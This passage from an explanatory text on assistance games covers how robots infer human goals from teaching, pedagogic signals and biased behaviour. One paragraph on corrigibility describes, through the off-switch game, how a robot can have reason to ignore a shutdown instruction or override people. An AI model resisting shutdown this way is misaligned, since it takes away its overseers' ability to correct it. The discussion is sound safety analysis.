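This limit is below 1 for every b below 1. Lazarski and Fisac call it an *inference ceiling*, because assuming a more rational human can't raise the belief above it. With b at 0.2, the belief rises to 0.31 if the robot assumes β = 1, and approaches 1/3 as β grows without limit. The ceiling exists because the action is optimal under both goals, so even a perfectly rational person who wants the L has no reason to avoid it.

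A belief of 1/3 is too low to change the robot's action, so it completes the L even though the human put a block at the side. A block on top would only have made it certain of the L. The human gets the wrong shape with either placement whenever 2b/(1 + b) is below 1/2, so the threshold in this game is b = 1/3.

The model allows only these two placements. A person could also put a block somewhere useless, but Lazarski and Fisac leave this out because it is very unlikely under either goal. They expect a robot that saw this to lose confidence and choose not to act, which would at least avoid building the wrong shape. Letting the person remove blocks would give them another way to avoid that.

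The ceiling also applies to each action separately. In this game, a side block can at most double the odds of the squat shape. Three independent signals that each doubled the odds would raise them from 1:4 to 2:1, and the robot would build the right shape. But the human has only one block left, and a robot that acts after every signal may do something irreversible before it receives the third.

A literal robot's conclusions can also depend on how the modeller counts actions, which has nothing to do with what the person wants. Lazarski and Fisac treat all four sides of the stack as one action, because the person doesn't care which way the shape faces. If each side counted separately, a human who wanted the L would have five equally good placements and choose a side 80% of the time. The ceiling at b = 0.2 would then fall from 0.33 to 0.24.

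With more than two goals, the literal robot divides its initial belief in each goal by the number of optimal actions under that goal, drops the goals that don't fit the observed action, and rescales the rest. In the cooking game, this calculation limited how much bread could raise the literal robot's belief in a sandwich, so the belief rose only to 0.6.

### Four levels of reasoning

A pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by considering a human who anticipates a literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac build it in four steps, named after the player and the depth of reasoning:

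- H0 is the literal human, who chooses as if working alone.
- R1 is the literal robot, which interprets every action as H0's.
- H2 is the pedagogic human, who chooses by predicting how R1 will interpret each action and respond.
- R3 is the pragmatic robot, which interprets every action as H2's.

Only R3 is meant to be built. It simulates the other three to work out what the person's action means.

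In the block game, each correctly placed block earns the pair 1 and each wrong one loses 1. The last two blocks therefore earn these totals:

| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if squat | Reward if L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

H2 doesn't know exactly what R1 will do, because R1 is Boltzmann-rational and sometimes picks the worse option. Let x be the probability that R1 puts its block at the side after the human does, and y the probability that it puts its block on top after the human does. Both responses are mistakes from R1's point of view when b is below 1/3. The human's options are then worth:

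| Human's block | Value if squat | Value if L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| Top | −2y | 2(1 − y) |

A human who wants the squat shape prefers the side by 2x + 2y, and a human who wants the L prefers the top by 2x − 2y. Both preferences are positive because x is larger than y. After the human places a block on top, R1 assigns the L a probability of 1 and rarely errs. After the human places a block at the side, R1 assigns the L a probability of only two-thirds and errs more often, and its error produces the squat shape. A human who wants the squat shape should therefore give R1 a chance to make this error, while a human who wants the L should avoid giving it that chance.

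A perfectly rational H2 acts on even the slightest preference, so R3 can be certain that a block at the side means the squat shape.

People interpret everyday language in much the same way. Ho and colleagues give the example of a friend who mentions having eaten some of the pizza in the refrigerator. This would be literally true even if the friend had eaten all of it, but the listener concludes that some is left because a friend who had finished it would have said so. Similarly, a block at the side is compatible with the human wanting the L, but R3 concludes that they don't want it because they would otherwise have put the block on top.

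The construction depends on R1 being imperfect. If R1 always took the action it thought best, x and y would both be zero, and neither human would have a reason to prefer either block. If R1 acted at random, x and y would both be 1/2. People who wanted the L would again be indifferent, so R3 would learn no more from a block at the side than R1 does. The imagined robot must be somewhat noisy to break the tie, just as teaching a literal robot on the grid worked best when that robot expected a moderate amount of human error.

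### Signalling without losing reward

In the block game, the human can signal either shape and the pair still earns 2, the most possible. Lazarski and Fisac call a game *action-separable* if every goal has its own best signals, which are not best for any other goal. Each of those signals, followed by the right response, must also earn as much as the pair could have earned if the robot had known the goal from the start.

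In these games, one round of reasoning is enough because the robot learns the goal from the signal, and the two players then earn the full-information reward under every goal. No pair of policies can do better, so their policies are optimal. Because both players receive the same reward, neither can gain by changing policy alone. Reasoning further, about a human who anticipates R3 and a robot that anticipates that human, would not increase the reward.

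Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, uses these properties to avoid planning over beliefs:

1. Find the actions that a perfectly rational literal human might take under each goal.
2. For each human action, work out what the literal robot would believe and how it would respond, including its occasional mistakes.
3. For each goal, find the human actions that earn the most given those responses.
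4. Stop if two goals share a best action, or if a best action loses reward even when the robot responds correctly.

If the algorithm doesn't stop, the robot uses the list as a codebook. The work grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, so ten goals and twenty actions each would need about 4,000 evaluations. The algorithm also requires the reward the pair could earn from each position when the goal is known, but calculating this is an ordinary planning problem. The algorithm assumes that the robot is uncertain for only one turn. This is exact here because the human's action reveals the goal, though it is usually too optimistic.

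The kitchen-floor example fails the last check because each drink has its own signal, but the human has to cross a wet corner to send it. The office-supplies game also fails because there are only three demonstrations for infinitely many values of θ, and some humans give up reward to send the right one. In such games, the human has to weigh the lost reward against the benefit of being understood, which this algorithm doesn't do.

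One advantage of signals that give up reward is that a literal robot can sometimes understand them. The step to the left on the kitchen floor shifted its belief strongly towards coffee, and the ceiling doesn't apply there because the step isn't optimal under either goal. A block at the side doesn't look like a mistake under either goal, so the literal robot learns little from it. Signals that give up no reward depend much more on the robot knowing that the person had a reason to choose between equally efficient actions.

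### How rational the human has to be

R3 becomes certain only in the limit of a perfectly rational human. With real people, R3's confidence depends on how strongly H2 prefers the right signal, and that preference can be tiny. When b is 0.2 and β is 5 for the imagined literal robot, x is about 0.034 and y is about 0.00005. A human who wants the squat shape then gains only about 0.07 by choosing the side, in a game where rewards range from −2 to 2.

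A robot that allows for human noise has to take this into account. Applying Lazarski and Fisac's formulas to b = 0.2 gives the following beliefs in the squat shape after a block at the side:

| β the robot assumes for the human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot, imagined R1 has β = 1 | Pragmatic robot, imagined R1 has β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
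| 20 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both values of β at 5, the pragmatic robot learns less than the literal one. In its model, someone who wants the L puts their block at the side 41% of the time, and someone who wants the squat shape does so only 59% of the time. Lazarski and Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the human's β has to grow exponentially with the imagined robot's β for the signal to stay clear. A designer can set the imagined robot's β to 1, as Lazarski and Fisac do in most of their calculations, but can't choose how reliable a real user imagines the robot to be.

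The algorithm's codebook doesn't account for this noise and always maps a block at the side to the squat shape. Suppose the person has a β of 5 and believes they are working with a literal robot whose β is also 5. They send the intended signal 59% of the time, so the pair builds the right shape 59% of the time. A literal robot would be right 80% of the time, because it always builds the L, which four in five people want.

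The pragmatic robot does much better once the person knows how it will respond. The right signal is then worth 2 more than the wrong one under either goal, instead of 0.07, and someone with a β of 5 would almost never choose the wrong signal. In practice, this benefit depends on whether people learn the code, perhaps after seeing the robot complete a few shapes. Lazarski and Fisac's validation doesn't address this because it had no participants. They computed both robots' beliefs for a range of priors and values of β, and the curves confirm that the formulas behave as the proofs predict in this game.

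### What "corrigible" means in the block game

Lazarski and Fisac call the literal robot *incorrigible* over a single turn, because someone who wants the squat shape can't get it to change course. They call the pragmatic robot *corrigible* because the person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. In *One Step to Alignment* (2026), an undergraduate thesis on the same result, Lazarski explains *corrigible* as "responsive to correction and one step from alignment".

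Safety researchers usually mean more than this by "corrigible". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its developers or users apply corrective interventions. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Soares and colleagues originally, in 2015, also wanted a system that tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The block-building robot has no shutdown button. Its human can choose only among the goals the robot already considers, so someone who wanted a third shape could not ask for it.

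Other work on assistance games does study shutdown, using the off-switch game. In this game, a robot that is unsure whether an action would help can propose it and let the human switch the robot off. The game's original assumptions give the robot good reason to do this, but the forum post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes how small changes can remove that reason. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the robot proposes an action worth −1, so the human tells it to shut down. The robot does better to stay on, because a different action might be worth 1 in each of the 99 remaining rounds. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this problem. The robot may also override people who often give the wrong answer, or stop asking if each question takes too much of their time. An assistant could therefore respond perfectly to signals about which shape to build and still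 have reasons to ignore an instruction to stop.

Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic robots give people more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. A single block has more influence on R3 than on R1, but that influence is useful only to someone who knows what the robot will infer from the block. Suppose a person wants an L and puts their block at the side without thinking about the robot, which is a perfectly efficient way to start. When b is below 1/3, the literal robot finishes the L, while the pragmatic robot builds the squat shape. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) makes misunderstandings with people who aren't teaching central to its case for literal robots.

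## When the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan give the example of a robot watching someone walk past a lawn. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine but doesn't know whether walking on the grass is. If the grass is off limits, everyone keeps to the pavement. If the grass is fine to cross, a literal human, who is just walking, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it's fine.

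Suppose the robot considers both possibilities equally likely and then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot's belief that the grass is fine falls to

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

A pragmatic robot's belief falls to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if they could. The literal robot is needlessly unsure if the person was teaching. But if the person was only walking, the pragmatic robot has ruled out something that is true one time in three, and Bayes' rule can't raise a belief of exactly zero.

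A robot that only had to guess would guess "off limits" in both cases, so the difference matters only if the robot's next action depends on how sure it is. Suppose it has an errand on the far side of the lawn. Crossing the grass earns 6 if the grass is fine and loses 20 if it isn't, and going round earns 0. The robot can also ask first, which subtracts 1. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot asks, since this earns 6/3 − 1 = 1 on average. The pragmatic robot goes round without asking. If the person crossed the grass, both robots cross too. The average payoffs are:

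| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Literal human | 2.25 | 1.50 |

### Ranking the four pairs

Milli and Dragan prove that these four pairs come in the same order, apart from ties, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff for human H and robot R. The proof takes three lines:

- U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pragmatic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human.
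- U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does.
- U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic), because the literal robot is the best response to the literal human.

The payoff can be task reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The proof allows the human to be irrational in any way, as long as teaching a literal robot does at least as well as not teaching it. The requirements on the robot are much stricter. It must respond optimally, so it needs the right prior and an exact model of the human it expects.

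Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to build the literal robot. Its worst result with these two humans is never worse than the pragmatic robot's worst, so a designer who knows nothing about the users and wants the best worst-case result should choose it.

A designer who has some idea of how many users teach needs to know how much the outcomes differ as well as how they rank. In the lawn example, the pragmatic robot gains 0.50 with a teacher and loses 0.75 with anyone else, so it's the better choice if more than 60% of people teach. If asking subtracted 1.8 instead of 1, the ranking would stay the same, but the gain would be 0.90 and the loss 0.15, so the pragmatic robot would be better if more than about 14% of people taught.

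### A test on recorded demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, in which some people only had to cross a grid and others also had to show a partner which colours were safe. The robots initially considered all eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours equally likely, watched a demonstration, and guessed the most probable combination. The pragmatic robot assumed the demonstrator behaved like the teacher in Ho and colleagues' revised model, who values both the task reward and an onlooker's belief in the truth.

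As the theory predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. But with people who were teaching, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot, though not significantly. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better, as expected. So the pragmatic robot lacked this advantage with people because real teachers differ from the model.

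One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70.0% taught and the rest just did the task. The pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so this explains only part of the result.

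They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two behaviours, choosing each step from the pedagogic model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. A single α of 0.5 fitted the group best, and the pragmatic robot was 97% accurate with people simulated this way. When each simulated person had the α that best fitted one real participant, accuracy fell to 90% again. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted the demonstrations far better than either pure model. Each pure model probably assigns almost no probability to some ordinary steps, so a robot that relies on one can become very confident in a conclusion after a single such step.

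These results come from one task with about 60 people. The task allowed no positive values for coloured tiles, so neither robot could mistake a person's loop over safe tiles for a sign that the person liked those tiles.

### Predicting people and understanding them

The obvious repair is to give the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicts people's steps much better. Milli and Dragan tried this, and the robot inferred the safe colours no more accurately. They use a small example with nine observations to show that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring goals. With the drinks and steps of the kitchen floor in place of their symbols, it looks like this:

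| | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who want coffee | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six people who want tea | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if coffee | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, if tea | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, if tea | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed proportions exactly and makes the nine steps four times as probable as model B does. Each model can also be used to infer which drink a person wants, starting from equal belief in coffee and tea. A step left always means coffee and a step right always means tea, so the models' inferences differ only for the three steps up. After a step up, the probability of tea is 1/2 under model A and 2/3 under model B. Two of the three people who stepped up wanted tea, so the probability of getting all nine drinks right is (1/2)³ = 0.125 under model A and (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148 under model B.

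The paper gives the second figure as (1/3)(2/3)³, which is about 0.099 and would make model B the worse of the two. This appears to be a misprint, since only two tea drinkers stepped up.

Model B does better here because its error offsets an error in the robot's prior. The robot starts by treating the possible preferences as equally likely, but two-thirds of these people want tea. With a prior of 2/3 for tea, model A would also reach 4/27, and model B would fall to 16/125, or 0.128. The tile experiment needs a different explanation, because each participant demonstrated all eight combinations, so an equal prior was correct.

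A more general reason is that inferring a person's goal depends only on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another. A model that captures habits people show whatever their goal, such as walking in straight lines, can predict their actions better without helping to tell the goals apart. Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the model that recovers goals best instead of the one that predicts actions best. This is harder to compute, because the calculation for each action must include every candidate goal.

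### Mismatched partners in the cooking game

Malik and colleagues had already paired each kind of simulated human with each kind of robot in their cooking game, using three ingredients and four recipes. The numbers below are the proportion of meals made correctly, and "noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| Human's behaviour | Pragmatic robot, expects rational human | Pragmatic robot, expects noisy human | Literal robot, expects rational human | Literal robot, expects noisy human |
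|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour matters far more than the robot's. Averaged over the four robots, a pedagogic human gets the right dish more than 90% of the time, a rational literal human 70% and a noisy literal human 41%. Three of the four robots have almost the same average, including a literal robot that works perfectly with a rational teacher. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers might do better to make robots easier to teach than to make them more pragmatic.

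Smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. In the two lower rows, Malik and colleagues report spreads of 0.45 to 0.50 around each proportion, which is about how much single meals vary when each either succeeds or fails. With a rational literal human, the pragmatic robot that expects a rational partner scores 0.743, and the literal robot that expects the same scores 0.698. According to the ranking, the literal robot can't do worse there if both robots play optimally, so the difference is probably due to chance. With a noisy literal human, the literal robot that expects such a human does best, as the ranking predicts.

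Malik and colleagues then tested five levels or kinds of human error, each with and without a habit of waiting. They created the habit by giving the human a bonus of 0.25 for every wait. This habit is hard for a pragmatic robot to handle because waiting can be a signal in the cooking game, so someone who simply likes to wait sends signals they don't mean. Teams still did much better when the human was pedagogic.

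Lazarski and Fisac answer Milli and Dragan with their argument about control, that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do even if its model of them is wrong. In their block-building game, when 20% of people want the squat shape, the literal robot is right 80% of the time, whether or not people teach it. The pragmatic robot is always right with people who use its code, but it is right only 60% of the time with efficient people who aren't thinking about the robot, because half of those who want the L start at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore does better than the literal one overall if more than half of people teach.

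If only 1% wanted the squat shape, about 98% of people would have to teach before the pragmatic robot did better. If 30% wanted it, about 14% would be enough. If more than a third wanted it, the two robots would build the same shape after every placement, so the pragmatic robot would have no disadvantage.

These calculations treat people's behaviour as fixed, as Milli and Dragan's ranking does. Their data couldn't show people adapting, because the demonstrations were recorded before either robot saw them. Someone who works with a pragmatic robot every day may learn its code, but no amount of practice would make the literal robot produce the squat shape. This argument is the strongest part of Lazarski and Fisac's reply, although they didn't test how many people would learn the code.

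Milli and Dragan show that a literal robot does better in the worst case, and that one well-regarded model of teaching isn't accurate enough to use on the people it was built to describe. This makes the literal robot a sensible default for first encounters. But it may not be better for a regular user, particularly in a task where efficient actions leave the robot's first guess unchanged.

### Learning how a user teaches

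A robot doesn't have to settle in advance on whether people teach. If a proportion p of people do, a robot in the block game can weigh both explanations of a block at the side. With 20% wanting the squat shape, its belief in that shape becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − p)/2).

This is 1/3 when nobody teaches, 1/2 when half of people do, and 1 when everyone does.

Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, go further and have the robot work out how each user teaches. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, φ) over the goal θ and the teaching strategy φ, and updates both at once:

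b′(θ, φ) ∝ b(θ, φ) P(a | s, θ, φ).

In the first example, a person sorts screws with a robot that doesn't know which lengths count as short. The person points out one short screw each round. Some people choose one near the maximum length that counts as short, so the robot can infer where the boundary is. Others pick a short screw at random.

Suppose the screws come in lengths from 1 to 10 and every boundary is equally likely. Half of users always point to the longest short screw, and the rest point to a short screw at random. If the person points to a 4, the robot gives a 48% chance that they are the kind of user who always points to the longest short screw. If they point to a 4 in the next two rounds as well, that chance rises to 97%, and the robot can be nearly sure that the boundary is at 4. If they point to a 2 and then a 5 instead, they must be choosing at random, and the robot can conclude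 only that the boundary is at 5 or above.

Losey and O'Malley simulated 100,000 users. The robot with the joint belief made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed one strategy for everybody. In another test, 90% of users chose screws near the boundary, but the robots initially assumed that both strategies were equally common. A robot that never revised this assumption did worse than one that assumed everybody chose near the boundary. The robot that kept updating it eventually did as well as one given each user's strategy.

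Simulated people then demonstrated a route policy on an eight-by-eight grid. They leaned to varying degrees towards cells with locally higher or lower reward than the task called for. The robot behaved better with the joint belief than with either fixed assumption, at every level of noise and every number of reward features. When some of the demonstrated actions followed none of the strategies on the robot's list, its estimate of the strategy got worse, but it lost little reward as a result.

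Milli and Dragan's results are less encouraging, since a robot that estimated how pedagogic each real person was did no better. Losey and O'Malley's users were simulated, mostly followed a strategy that the robot already had on its list, and kept to the same strategy whatever the robot did. If users learned the robot's code as they went along, the robot would need to allow for changes in their strategy, which Losey and O'Malley mention it could do by gradually forgetting old evidence.

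More observations help only if the possible explanations predict different behaviour. The robot can't work out from a hundred more loops over orange tiles whether the person likes the tiles or is showing that they're safe.

### Slips, biases, false beliefs and missing options

Teaching is only one reason someone might do something that looks inefficient. A person who steps left into the wet corner of the kitchen floor probably wants coffee, whatever the reason for the detour. But a robot that is also learning what the person thinks of wet floors needs to know why the person stepped there.

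| Why the person stepped left | What would help to identify the reason |
|---|---|
| To show the robot that they want coffee | They step up when the robot isn't learning |
| A slip | They rarely do it again |
| A bias, such as thinking only one step ahead | They make similar choices in other tasks, with or without the robot |
| A false belief that the floor is dry | They stop once someone tells them it is wet |
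| The way up was blocked | They step up once it is clear |

None of these tests is conclusive. Treiman and colleagues, for instance, found that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers after the training ended, so teaching behavior can become a habit that continues when there is no learner.

Like teaching, biases can make a person's behaviour more informative to a robot that expects them and mislead one that doesn't. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including shortsightedness, optimism and overconfidence about controlling events, in small random environments with 64 possible rewards. When the robot had the right model of the person's irrationality, seven of the eight kinds could, at the right strength, reveal more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

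The driving example shows why. A driver who plans well merges between two cars however much they care about speed. A shortsighted driver merges if they care little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if they care a lot. The robot began with four equally likely rewards. Watching the driver with the longest planning horizon barely reduced the robot's uncertainty, while watching the most shortsighted driver reduced it to about the level of two equally likely rewards. The efficient action here, like the step up for coffee or tea, fits too many goals to show which one the person has.

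When the robot assumed the same biased people were Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may take a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further off, and the robot then concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good. The robot didn't need an exact model of the bias. In many cases it did better than with the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or even the wrong form of shortsightedness. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate a task, which would be another way of giving up reward to teach, but they didn't test this, or anything else, with real people.

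A person's false beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose crossing the wet corner loses one point on average, because there is a one in ten chance of a fall that loses 10 points. A person who wants coffee and doesn't know the floor is wet will step left as often as up. A robot that assumes the person knows about the risk will conclude that they don't mind falling, and may later send them across a wet floor.

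If the robot is wrong about the transition probabilities behind a person's choices, the reward it infers may not even identify the best policies. The standard models have the same weakness if the robot is wrong about how much the person discounts the future. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that no method which derives behaviour from Q* is robust to these errors. If a quantity isn't robust to an error, nothing computed from it is either.

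Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every policy identically. They count a model as robust only if the distance stays below a chosen limit for every reward under consideration. They conclude that, in the worst case, a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. A robot that considers only a few rewards, such as coffee and tea, has fewer wrong rewards it could infer.

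The robot can also be wrong about what the person was able to choose. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that thinks they also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

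In simulations, robots were given lists of the paths a person could have demonstrated across a grid, each wrong in a different way. Each robot's loss was the reward it missed compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The typical loss was zero. The average was also close to zero when the best path among the real options and the robot's list was one the person could choose. When it wasn't, the average was 0.23 if the robot's list included all the real options and 2.06 if it left some out. A few very large losses, the worst almost 25, accounted for much of the 2.06 average.

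In one of the paper's examples, a person picks the better of two bad paths through lava. The robot's list of the person's options leaves out the other bad path and includes shorter ones with less lava, so the person seems to have chosen the worst option. The robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when in fact they dislike both.

Freedman and colleagues advise designers to assume that people have many options, because in their simulations a list with extra options did less damage than one that left real options out. This advice is riskier for a pragmatic robot, because it draws conclusions from what people could have done and didn't. Suppose a locked gate kept the walker off the lawn. Their walk on the pavement is then no evidence about whether the grass is fine to walk on, so the robot's belief that it is fine should stay at 1/2. Without knowing about the gate, a literal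 robot lowers that belief to 1/3, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to 0.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

A robot might try to learn both what a person wants and how they pursue it, with no assumptions about either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible, even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

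Suppose someone always walks efficiently to the coffee machine. They may want coffee and plan well. They may want to avoid coffee but plan so badly that they always do the worst thing for that aim. Or they may want nothing and simply follow a routine. All three explanations fit everything the person does, and watching them in other kitchens won't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit what they do there. For any reward and any behaviour, there is some way of planning that would lead a person with that reward to behave that way. So whatever the robot does, there is a reward it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

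Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Describing a person who hates coffee and plans terribly takes hardly any more code than describing one who likes it and plans well, since the program only has to reverse two signs. Describing the routine takes little more code than describing the behaviour itself. An accurate account of a real person would also have to specify the strength of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the true explanation to be longer than the empty ones, though they argue for this last step rather than prove it.

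The robot therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. It cannot learn these from observation alone, however much it observes. The Boltzmann formula and Losey and O'Malley's list of teaching strategies are both examples. Chan and colleagues' robots could learn from biased people because they were given the kind of bias in advance. People can judge one another's mistakes and often agree about them, so they must share many such assumptions.

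A robot that sees someone step into the wet corner can also ask, "Were you showing me something?" The answer is also behaviour that the robot has to interpret, and it helps only if the robot assumes that people usually mean what they say.
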